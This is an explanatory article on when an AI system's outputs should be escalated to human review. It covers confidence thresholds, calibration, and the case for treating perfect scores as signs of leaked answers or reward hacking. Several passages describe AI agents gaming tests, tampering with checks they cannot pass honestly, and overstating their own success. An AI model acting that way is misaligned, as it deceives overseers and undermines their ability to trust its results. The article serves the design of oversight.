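# High confidence and perfect scores as triggers for extra oversight of AI

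## How AI outputs are chosen for human review

Escalation means passing an AI system's output or decision to a person, or to a stronger check, before it takes effect. Online platforms use it in content moderation, where software decides on most posts and refers the rest to people. Coding assistants escalate when they ask a programmer for permission to run a command. In most schemes, the system escalates only when it is unsure. A less common proposal is to also bring in a reviewer when confidence is unusually high or a result looks too good. Checking only unsure outputs would miss a wrong answer given with near-certainty, and a perfect test score may come from a broken test.

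### Why people cannot check everything

Humans review only some AI outputs because there are too many to check them all. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes moderation pipelines built on large language models (LLMs, the text-producing systems behind chatbots). These pipelines face the choice between trusting the model and calling in a human billions of times a day, which is more than any staff could handle.

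The other reason to limit human review is that reviewers' attention is limited, which would matter even if their time cost nothing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. That figure alone proves little, because most of those requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one request, partway through, showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and people in a test environment may take less care than they would with their own files, but these caveats don't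 explain the fall within sessions as easily. Each extra request seems to make the next review worse, so a new trigger for review would take up reviewers' time and probably make their other reviews less reliable.

### The threshold rule

The standard way to choose AI outputs for human review predates language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input, which is now called a reject option in machine learning. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for using it: ambiguity, where the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data.

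Let p be the probability that an output is right, e the cost of a wrong output that takes effect, and r the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

- Acting costs (1 − p) × e on average.
- Escalating costs r, whatever the output.
- Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when p is at least 1 − r/e.

Suppose a human review costs $20 and an error costs $100. The threshold for acting without review is then a 1 − 20/100 = 0.8 probability that the output is right. At 90 percent, the expected loss from acting is $10, less than the cost of a review, so the system acts. At 70 percent, the expected loss is $30, so the system escalates the output to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold does as well, provided the probabilities are exact.

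The decision under Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so the rule never flags an output for being too confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with this same threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96.

The costs are often guesses. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on the moderator's hourly wage and the cost of an error on the customers it drives away, which made a review about 0.64 times as costly as an error. The formula would put the threshold at 0.36. They instead searched for the threshold on held-out data, using a cost function that also credits each error caught, and found the best value near 0.5.

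*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to an agent, a model that takes a series of actions rather than giving just one answer. The agent answers questions from hospital records by writing database queries. It scores +1 for a right answer, 0 for withholding an answer and −λ for a wrong one. The same algebra gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. With GPT-4o, now an old model, and the mildest penalty, the share of questions answered fell from 84 to 55 percent, while accuracy on those answers rose from 54 to 69 percent. At the harshest penalty the system withheld nearly every answer, which is how the rule is meant to work, though a hospital would be unlikely to want such a system.

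Current guides for builders treat a confidence threshold as one of several conditions for escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating when the estimated chance of success is too low, when the action cannot be undone, or when it exceeds a spending limit. An agent's uncertain actions can also go to a larger model instead of a person, as in *ReDAct* (2026).

Two related frameworks loosen Chow's assumptions. *Selective prediction* does not require explicit penalties, and instead describes a system by its coverage (the share of cases it handles alone) and its selective risk (the error rate on those cases). *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) plots one against the other as a risk-coverage curve. A designer can either fix the tolerable risk and maximise coverage or fix coverage and minimise risk, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective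 Classification* (2024) sets out. *Learning to defer* does not assume that the reviewer is always right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that, if there is no penalty for consulting the expert, the best policy defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right should therefore keep a case if the expert's chance is 55 percent, while a model with a 95 percent chance should defer if the expert's is 99 percent. Even in orthodox theory, high confidence does not rule out review, because the decision depends on how much the reviewer would add.

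### When the threshold rule fails

Everything above assumes that p is known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the simplest case, a constant bias. If confidence runs 15 percentage points too high and the threshold is 80 percent, the system acts on outputs with as little as a 65 percent chance of being right. In the dollar example, it would accept an expected loss of up to $35 to avoid a $20 review.

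If confidence scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, the outputs keep their order, and moving the threshold fixes the problem. Scores that rank outputs in the wrong order are a worse problem. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of what passes if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Doku calls a violation of this condition an inversion zone. Inversion zones appeared in film-rating data split by date, where confidence based on the number of past observations did no better at avoiding them than abstaining at random, because plenty of old data can mislead once tastes have changed. A high-confidence trigger would make obvious sense if there were an inversion zone at the very top of the scale, with the most confident outputs less accurate than those just below.

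Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that using a risk threshold to decide when to intervene in an agent's work is best only if the benefit of intervening grows with the risk. Two half-finished tasks can be equally likely to fail even when a simple question would save one and nothing would save the other.

### Where the confidence number comes from

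A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The *token probability* method combines the probabilities of an answer's tokens into a confidence score, for instance by taking their geometric mean. This takes little computation, but it measures how likely the answer's text is given the text before it, which is not quite the chance that the answer is true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them.

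*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. It requires no access to the model's internals, but it can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

A model's confidence can be measured by asking it the same question several times and checking how often its answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model states. It takes the majority answer, usually from four attempts, and averages the stated confidence across the attempts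 that gave that answer.

*Semantic entropy* uses the whole spread of meanings, not just the largest group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy, −Σ q ln q, where q is each group's share of the answers. In the simplest version, ten answers with one meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Entropy can reveal inconsistency, as when a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues say plainly that their method does not help with self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats every time. Agreement has the same limitation, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal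 Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges.

A builder can also train a separate model to predict whether an output is correct. Bachar and colleagues feed token probabilities, stated confidence and a few warning flags into a regression. Song and colleagues train small classifiers to read the agent's transcript, including error messages. Both methods need past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong.

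### Calibration and ranking

A confidence measure can be judged on its *calibration* and, separately, on how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If it is calibrated, 90 percent of the answers given at 90 percent confidence are right. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that is right 84 percent of the time and gives every answer 84 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

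*AUROC* instead measures the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong output as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, these signals are useful but far from perfect. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording alone. In Kim and Kang's tests on fixed answers, stated confidence averaged 0.702, while token probability scored from 0.549 to 0.757 depending on the text before the answer.

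The following invented example has two models, each with 1,000 outputs in the same three bands of confidence.

| Confidence | Outputs | Model A: wrong | Model A: accuracy | Model B: wrong | Model B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 60% | 30 | 85% |
| 85% | 400 | 60 | 85% | 40 | 90% |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 95% | 90 | 77.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 84% | 160 | 84% |

Both models have an average confidence of 84 percent and an accuracy of 84 percent, so both look well calibrated on average. Model A is also well calibrated within each confidence band, and its 20 mistakes at 95 percent confidence are the one in twenty expected at that level. Model B makes 90 mistakes at the same confidence. It tends to give correct outputs lower confidence than incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.42, below the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.74 for Model A.

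At the earlier prices of 20 dollars a review and 100 dollars an error, with a threshold of 0.8, the standard rule reviews the 60 percent band for both models. This costs 4,000 dollars per model and prevents 8,000 dollars of errors for Model A and 3,000 for Model B. Reviewing Model B's most confident band would cost 8,000 dollars and prevent 9,000 dollars of errors, while reviewing the same band for Model A would prevent only 2,000.

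Model B is an exaggerated example, but real models can also have biases that offset each other. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how readily it escalated. The estimate averaged 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on a set of loan applications to 27 points too high on a set of Wikipedia comments.

### Three versions of the proposal

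The proposal is for an overseer to escalate some outputs because their confidence or score is high, in addition to those escalated because of doubt. People mean at least three different things by this.

**Reviewing outputs with high confidence** requires only a cut-off, say 95 percent, but it is the hardest version to defend on cost alone. For a model like A, it spends 20 dollars to avert an expected loss of 5. It would also select almost everything from the small models that nearly always state near-maximum confidence. A defender can fairly reply that confident errors do more damage because nobody downstream double-checks them. Chow's formula can account for this by raising the threshold for acting to 0.95 if a confident error costs 400 dollars instead of 100. But then the reason for review is the size of the loss, and high confidence only indicates where the loss is large.

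**An overseer can review outputs whose confidence exceeds past accuracy on similar tasks.** *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, when asked to judge finished software fixes, predicted a 73 percent success rate when the true rate was 35 percent. An overseer who knows the true rate should distrust the prediction, but it is simpler to correct the confidence and apply Chow's rule as before. An output with a 35 percent chance of being right then goes to review at any threshold above 35 percent, with no special trigger. This version is therefore mainly a repair of the uncertainty trigger. It is useful in its own right when there are too few past cases to correct the confidence scale, or when a jump in confidence on a hard task is itself a sign that something has broken.

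**An improbably good score can also trigger review.** The score may be a test result or a training reward, and the trigger doesn't depend on anyone having expressed confidence. Suppose an agent that has passed 60 percent of comparable tasks now passes twenty out of twenty. If the tasks are independent, this would happen by luck about once in 27,000 tries. The answers may have leaked, the agent may have found a way to pass the tests without doing the work (called reward hacking), or the agent may have improved. Chow's rule can't distinguish between these explanations, because its p is the probability that a single output is right and doesn't measure whether the process that produced the score is sound.

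### What a trigger has to compare with

A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, which cannot be measured from a single output. Whether it proves right or wrong, one answer given at 95 percent confidence does not show on its own how well the model is calibrated. Even a calibrated model gets about one in twenty such answers wrong.

Even a review of twenty answers can miss an overconfident model. Suppose a model gives 95 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time, and a reviewer flags it if at least four of the twenty answers are wrong. The reviewer would flag a calibrated model less than 2 percent of the time, so a flag is evidence of overconfidence. But the reviewer would flag the overconfident model only 59 percent of the time.

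Any workable trigger therefore has to compare the output with outside evidence. Confidence should be compared with the system's record of accuracy on tasks of the same kind. The kind has to be narrow, because a record that pooled loans and Wikipedia comments would have made GPT-5-mini's confidence look sound. A score should be compared with an estimate of what is achievable without cheating, or with a second result from a held-out test that the system could not see or prepare for.

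The uncertainty trigger sends people only the doubtful outputs, so it produces no record of how accurate the confident ones are. Reviewers would see a difference between Model A and Model B only in the 60 percent band, where B would look better. To find out whether confident outputs need review, someone has to check at least a sample of them.

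## Probability theory: when a perfect result should lower trust

Ordinary probability theory can show when a perfect result deserves less trust than a slightly imperfect one. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest treatment. It considers hidden failures, which are faults in the process that produces the evidence that make good results appear whatever the truth. A badly run police line-up may steer every witness to the suspect, and a broken test suite may pass any program. Such faults are rare, so a single favourable result is little evidence of one, but a long unbroken run does suggest one because a sound process makes occasional mistakes. The paper mentions Mendel's plant-breeding data, which aroused suspicion for a century because they matched his theory so closely.

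### Bayes' rule with a hidden failure

Bayes' rule converts the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. For a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

A hidden failure changes what goes into P(E | H) and P(E | not H). If a fraction c of procedures are faulty, each of those terms becomes a mixture:

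P(E | H) = (1 − c) × P(E | H, sound) + c × P(E | H, faulty)

The main example is the identity parade, the British name for a police line-up, in which a witness looks for the culprit among the suspect and several people who are not under suspicion. Gunn and colleagues took their accuracy figures from a 1994 experiment with staged crimes. Witnesses picked the culprit 52 percent of the time when he was present, but 80 percent of them picked somebody when he was absent. If those mistaken picks are spread evenly over a parade of six, an innocent suspect has a 0.133 chance of being picked.

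The other numbers are assumptions. Half of suspects are guilty, and one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person there who fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not he is guilty. Witnesses do not influence one another.

Suppose three witnesses all pick the suspect.

- If he is guilty, the chance of this is 0.99 × 0.52³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.1392 + 0.0073 = 0.1465.
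- If he is innocent, it is 0.99 × 0.133³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.0023 + 0.0073 = 0.0096.
- Guilt and innocence started out equally likely, so the probability of guilt is 0.1465 / (0.1465 + 0.0096), or about 0.94.

With ten witnesses, the same calculation gives 0.0049 for a guilty suspect and 0.0035 for an innocent one, and the probability of guilt is only 0.59. Nearly all of the 0.0035 comes from biased parades, since ten witnesses in a sound parade would agree on an innocent man only about two times in a billion.

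| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilt, if no parade is ever biased | Guilt, if 1% of parades are biased | Chance that this parade was biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 91.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% | 23.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 58.5% | 83.0% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 50.0% | 99.9% |

A fourth witness against the suspect helps him, because after three identifications a fourth is more likely if he is innocent than if he is guilty. If he is innocent, three identifications would be so unlikely in a sound parade that this one was probably biased (a 76 percent chance), and a fourth witness would pick him about 71 percent of the time. If he is guilty, bias isn't needed to explain the three identifications, so the parade was probably sound, and a fourth witness would pick him only 54 percent of the time.

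When bias is rarer, more witnesses have to agree before the probability of guilt starts to fall, but it still falls. If only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at 99.7 percent when five witnesses agree, and it is slightly lower with ten than with three.

Disagreement among the witnesses, however, restores trust. If nine witnesses out of ten pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is 82 percent, and if only eight do, it is 97 percent, because two witnesses would seldom pick someone else in a biased identity parade. In its most general form, the high-score trigger is an upper threshold beyond which the evidence points to a broken process. Gunn and colleagues conclude that a rule which accepts a claim once the evidence passes some threshold may need such an upper threshold as well.

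### How far to believe the numbers

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, found the paper's mathematics interesting but its application to police work unpersuasive. The paper contains no data on real identity parades with many witnesses, and he suspected that its result depended heavily on an assumption of independence.

If ten independent witnesses each have a 52 percent chance of identifying a guilty suspect, all ten would pick him in about one unbiased identity parade in 690. A biased parade would produce ten out of ten about one time in three. Unanimity lowers trust only because of this difference. If the culprit had a scar that everybody noticed, the witnesses would no longer be independent. Honest witnesses would tend to succeed together, and unanimity would not be strange. A reader of Gelman's post pointed out that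 a conspicuous feature could also confuse every witness in the same way, even in a properly run parade, which would make shared error more common than 1 percent.

The direction of the effect seems solid, but the location of the peak seems uncertain. Setting an upper threshold requires knowing how often an honest process would produce a perfect result, and multiplying individual success rates together will often give much too low an estimate.

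### The Talmudic rule on unanimous verdicts

Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, the rabbinical court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and needed at least 13 votes to condemn. According to the Talmud, if all 23 voted to condemn, the defendant went free.

They modelled this with estimates from modern juries, in which each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.75 and an innocent one with probability 0.14. They also assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that jurors in a biased trial would vote to convict 95 percent of the time. If 1 percent of trials are biased, a unanimous vote to convict implies only a 59 percent chance of guilt. With one dissenter the chance rises to 79 percent, with two to 95 percent and with three to 99 percent. On the same assumptions, releasing defendants condemned unanimously would save about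 31 percent of the innocent people whom the court would otherwise condemn, while freeing only about 0.4 percent of the guilty.

The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. In the passage translated on Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*, the court had to wait overnight before condemning anyone, in case one of the judges thought of a reason to acquit. If every judge had already decided on guilt, nobody was left to look for one. This worry about closed minds has little to do with the statistics of votes. The meaning of the ruling is also disputed. Feldman, in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara*, calls it shocking enough to invite reinterpretation, and another of Gelman's readers took it to mean that a case should stay open to new evidence. Gunn and colleagues also concede that the votes were not independent, because the judges talked to one another. The rule therefore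 gives the model little support, though it is a good illustration of it.

### When trust falls below its starting point

In the parade example, the probability of guilt falls towards 50 percent because it started there. If 80 percent of suspects were guilty, it would fall towards 80 percent. A parade that is certainly biased provides no evidence about the suspect, so the overseer returns to what he believed before hearing any witnesses. The news story that Gelman was responding to described this as no better than a random guess, which is misleading because a random guess in a parade of six would be right one time in six. The model shows that a perfect result can be worthless as evidence, but not that it counts against the claim.

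Evidence lowers the probability of a claim below its starting point only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. A failure that produces perfect results must therefore occur more often when the claim is false. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a Roman pot that laboratory tests keep attributing to Britain. Some potters contaminated their clay in a way that produces the British result regardless of origin. An endless run of British results leaves the probability of British origin at 50 percent if half of the contaminated pots are British, and at 80 percent if 80 percent of them are. By the same logic, if 80 percent of biased identity parades had innocent suspects, unanimous identifications would push the probability of guilt down towards 20 percent.

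Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a case in software testing where a perfect result lowers confidence. The claim was that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand uses. The oracle, which decides whether each test output is right, might be faulty, and their model assumes that a faulty oracle never reports a failure. It also assumes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle and the software are both more likely to be wrong. In one version, confidence in the claim started at 99.6 percent and dropped to 66.8 percent after 17,921 tests without a failure. The probability of a faulty oracle had risen from 0.6 to 47 percent, and the probability of a wrong specification from 0.4 to 33 percent.

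Littlewood and Wright searched by computer for numbers that would produce this result, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Their example is rather contrived and shows only that the result is possible. But the link it relies on is plausible for AI systems, because a model has more reason to tamper with a test it cannot pass honestly.

They also prove that a clean test record cannot lower the probability that software is perfect. Perfect software is certain to pass every test, so a clean record is at least as likely if the software is perfect as if it is not. A perfect score is therefore suspicious only if honest work is expected to score less than perfectly.

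### What removes the effect

More agreement can eventually raise confidence again if the evidence remains slightly informative even after the failure. Suppose a biased parade leads witnesses to pick a guilty suspect 95 percent of the time and an innocent one 85 percent of the time, instead of 90 percent for both. The probability of guilt still falls from its peak, to 79 percent with ten unanimous witnesses, but then rises as the weak evidence accumulates, reaching 90 percent with twenty.

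If the failure destroys all information, more of the same evidence is useless, and only repairing the process helps. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic software uses to check that a number is prime. Each round accepts a non-prime number with probability at most 1/4, so 64 rounds should accept one at most once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. But a cosmic ray can flip a single bit of the program in memory and make it accept every number. For a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month, they put the chance of this at 2.6 in 10 trillion, more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate expected from 64 rounds. Running a thousand more rounds would not change that figure, but memory that detects and corrects flipped bits would nearly eliminate the risk. Passing more rounds never lowers trust in this example, because a working test always accepts a true prime, but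 the chance of a memory error limits how high trust can rise.

Agreement can also be more convincing than the hidden-failure model suggests. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss reports that are "too odd not to be true", where several independent witnesses make an implausible statement more credible than they would make a plausible one. In an invented example, each of two independent witnesses is equally likely to know the culprit and name him, or to know nothing and name a suspect at random. If there are two suspects and both witnesses name Smith, the probability that Smith did it rises from 50 to 90 percent. If there are a hundred suspects, it rises from 1 to 99 percent, because two ignorant witnesses would hardly ever pick the same name.

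Philosophers have disagreed about how far this goes. Olsson objected to parts of an earlier account by L. Jonathan Cohen, and the replies did not persuade him. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) distinguishes two kinds of improbable report. When a witness names the winning ticket in a fair lottery, the report is very improbable only because there are so many tickets, and it should not lower our trust in him. Other improbable reports do damage a witness's credibility, though agreement with an independent witness can restore it.

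The two puzzles differ in what happens when the process goes wrong. Witnesses who don't know the culprit spread their answers over a hundred names, so agreement among them is strong evidence, but witnesses in a biased identity parade tend to pick the same man, so their agreement means little. Adding a 1 percent chance that the two witnesses had conspired to accuse Smith in particular, whether or not he was guilty, cuts the probability of his guilt from 99 percent to 21 percent. Similarly, agreement among a language model's repeated answers is good evidence only if its mistakes vary between attempts, and when its errors are self-consistent, it repeats the same wrong answer.

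### A perfect score on fifty tests

A test suite is a parade with tests in place of witnesses. Suppose a coding agent's program passes all 50 tests in a suite. Beforehand, the overseer put the chance of a compromised process, in which leaked answers or reward hacking make every test pass, at 2 percent. Let q be the probability that an honest system passes any one test, and assume for now that the tests are independent. Then

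P(compromised | 50 out of 50) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × q⁵⁰)

| Honest pass rate per test (q) | Chance of an honest 50 out of 50 | Chance of compromise after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 21% |
| 98% | 36% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 61% | 3.3% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2.1% |

How strongly a perfect score suggests compromise varies across the rows with the honest system's pass rate. An honest system that passes 90 percent of tests would get all 50 right about once in 194 attempts, so compromise is the better explanation. At 99 percent, a perfect score is the most likely honest result, and it raises the probability of compromise only from 2 percent to about 3. If a review costs 20 dollars and an undetected compromise costs 100, as in the earlier example, a review is worth the money when the chance of compromise is over 20 percent. Using a perfect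 score to trigger review would therefore be worthwhile up to a pass rate of about 95 percent and would waste money above it.

A perfect score therefore becomes weaker evidence of cheating as systems improve, even if they cheat exactly as often as before. A test suite that gave good warning for last year's model may give none for this year's, and the scores will not show the change. Longer suites can make up for this, but they need many more tests. If an honest system passes each test 99 percent of the time, it takes 500 tests for a perfect score to imply a 76 percent chance of compromise. Harder suites can be much shorter, because a perfect score on a few tasks that no honest system is likely to solve is a better warning than one on hundreds of tasks that an honest system usually solves.

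The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows q, which is doubtful for a new model. Suppose he thinks the honest pass rate is equally likely to be 90 or 99 percent. After a perfect score, there is a 6 percent chance that the system is compromised and a 93 percent chance that it is honest with a pass rate of 99 percent. The score mainly raises his estimate of the system's ability. An overseer who had assumed a 90 percent pass rate would have put the chance of compromise at 80 percent on the same evidence, and would probably have accused an honest system.

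Gelman's doubt about independence applies here. Tests of one program tend to pass or fail together, because a single misunderstanding can cause many failures and a correct design passes every test. In the extreme case, an honest system with an average pass rate of 90 percent passes every test nine times out of ten, when it understands the task, and fails every test otherwise. The chance of compromise after a perfect score is then 2.2 percent, not 80 percent. An overseer can estimate the rate of honest perfect scores better from past records than from theory, by counting how often comparable systems got them when they could not have cheated.

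An agent might have seen the answers and still written a good program. Whether a perfect score should lower trust in the program itself therefore depends, again, on how strongly compromised tests are linked to bad programs. Suppose only bad programs come with compromised tests. If a good program passes each test with probability 0.9, a perfect score counts against the program when more than one in 194 bad programs gets a perfect score through compromise. If that probability is 0.99, more than 61 percent of bad programs would have to get a perfect score this way.

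### Choosing the best of many results

So far each score has come from a single attempt, but developers try many prompts, models or training runs and keep the one with the best score. This selection inflates the best score even if nobody has cheated and every test is fair. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. The winning estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. The average rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty.

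If ten versions of a model would each get 70 percent of questions right in the long run, their scores on a 100-question test will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of the ten will score about 77 percent on average. A developer who reports that score overstates the model's ability by about 7 points, even though the model did get that score.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a three-line proof that does not depend on the shape of the errors. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the option which is really best. Its true value is no higher than the best option's. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. This difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more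 for the chosen option.

The curse is milder if the options' true values differ. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an average overstatement of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. The curse is also milder if the estimates share their errors. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, choosing the highest doesn't add to the overstatement, but the chosen estimate is still too high by that amount.

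Choosing the top-scoring option may still be a good decision, as Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse*; only the estimate attached to it is too optimistic. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, moving noisier estimates further. If true values and errors vary equally, an estimate 2 points above average becomes 1 point above. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those prior expectations. Because of the curse, a high-score trigger should compare the best of a hundred runs with the expected best of a hundred honest runs. The best run would nearly always look suspicious if compared with the average honest run.

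Selection also affects systems that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping whatever scores higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement for the best of K candidates, when each round uses fresh test questions, as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). If measured gains have a standard deviation of 4 points and half of the variance is noise, the best of ten candidates looks on average about 3 points better than it is. Accepting only apparent improvements makes this problem worse when most changes do harm. If a change lowers performance by 1 point and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement 16 percent of the time. In those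 cases the measured result is on average 1.5 points too high, so the system records an average gain of half a point from a change that did harm.

### Why errors collect at the top

When noise is well-behaved, as with a normal distribution, selecting harder still helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which argues for selecting on deliberately pessimistic estimates, restates the classical result that the expected maximum of N standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 ln N), which is 3.7 for a thousand candidates and 5.3 for a million. The error therefore grows slowly as candidates are added, and true quality grows too.

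Rare large errors behave differently. Suppose the true quality of training runs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals the true quality, except that a bug adds 10 points in 1 percent of runs, regardless of their quality.

| Runs scoring above | Share with the bug | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.39 |
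| 4 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

The score plays the same role here as the number of witnesses in the identity parade. Selecting for higher scores improves quality up to a point, after which it mostly picks runs affected by the bug. By a cut-off of 4, the selected runs have the highest scores but are no better or worse than runs picked at random, because the bug affects good and bad runs alike.

In this example, quality would recover at scores above 10, since the bug adds at most 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that quality does not recover if the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, which roughly means that enormous errors, though rare, are much more common than enormous true values. An extreme score is then more likely to come from one huge error than from high true value. If error and true value are independent, the average true value of everything scoring above a cut-off returns to the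 ordinary average as the cut-off rises without limit. Researchers have seen a similar rise and fall in experiments that train language models too hard against a learned reward. The theorem doesn't specify the score at which quality starts to fall, and with light-tailed errors it may never fall.

The usual safeguard is to choose on one set of data and measure the winner on another. This works against noise, because fresh questions do not repeat the same lucky errors, but it can fail when both sets share a flaw. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model of treatment effects is accurate on the available data and the analyst splits the data properly, yet the predicted benefit of the best treatment is entirely illusory. The optimiser had picked an extreme treatment with almost no examples in the data, and the linear model greatly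 overestimated its benefit. A held-out test catches this sort of error only if it measures what the selected system does, using a method that does not share the original test's mistakes.

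## Scientific results that looked too good

Scientists were suspicious of improbably perfect results long before anyone had to supervise AI. Their record is useful because in many cases someone later rechecked the data or the claim and found out whether the suspicion was justified.

### Mendel's ratios

Between 1856 and 1863 Gregor Mendel crossed garden peas and worked out the basic laws of heredity from the proportions in which traits reappeared. His theory predicted, for example, three round seeds for every wrinkled one in the second generation after a cross. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones. An exact 3:1 split would have been 5,493 to 1,831, so his count was off by 19 seeds, while the standard deviation from chance alone is about 37.

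One close result is unremarkable. The statistician Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, asked whether all the results together were too close. He used the chi-square statistic, which adds up squared deviations from the theory, scaled so that chance contributes about 1 for each independent comparison. Statisticians usually look for totals that are too large, but Fisher was looking for one that was too small. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, reproduce his figures:

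| Experiments | Total expected from chance | Total observed | Chance of a worse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 95% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 74% |
| Two traits at once | 8 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Egg and pollen ratios | 15 | 3.7 | 99.87% |
| Three traits at once | 26 | 15.3 | 95% |
| Variation between plants | 20 | 12.5 | 90% |
| All | 84 | 41.6 | 99.993% |

Most of the rows would not look suspicious on their own, but honest experiments would fit the theory this well across all the rows about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated the whole programme a million times and got a rate of 2 in 100,000.

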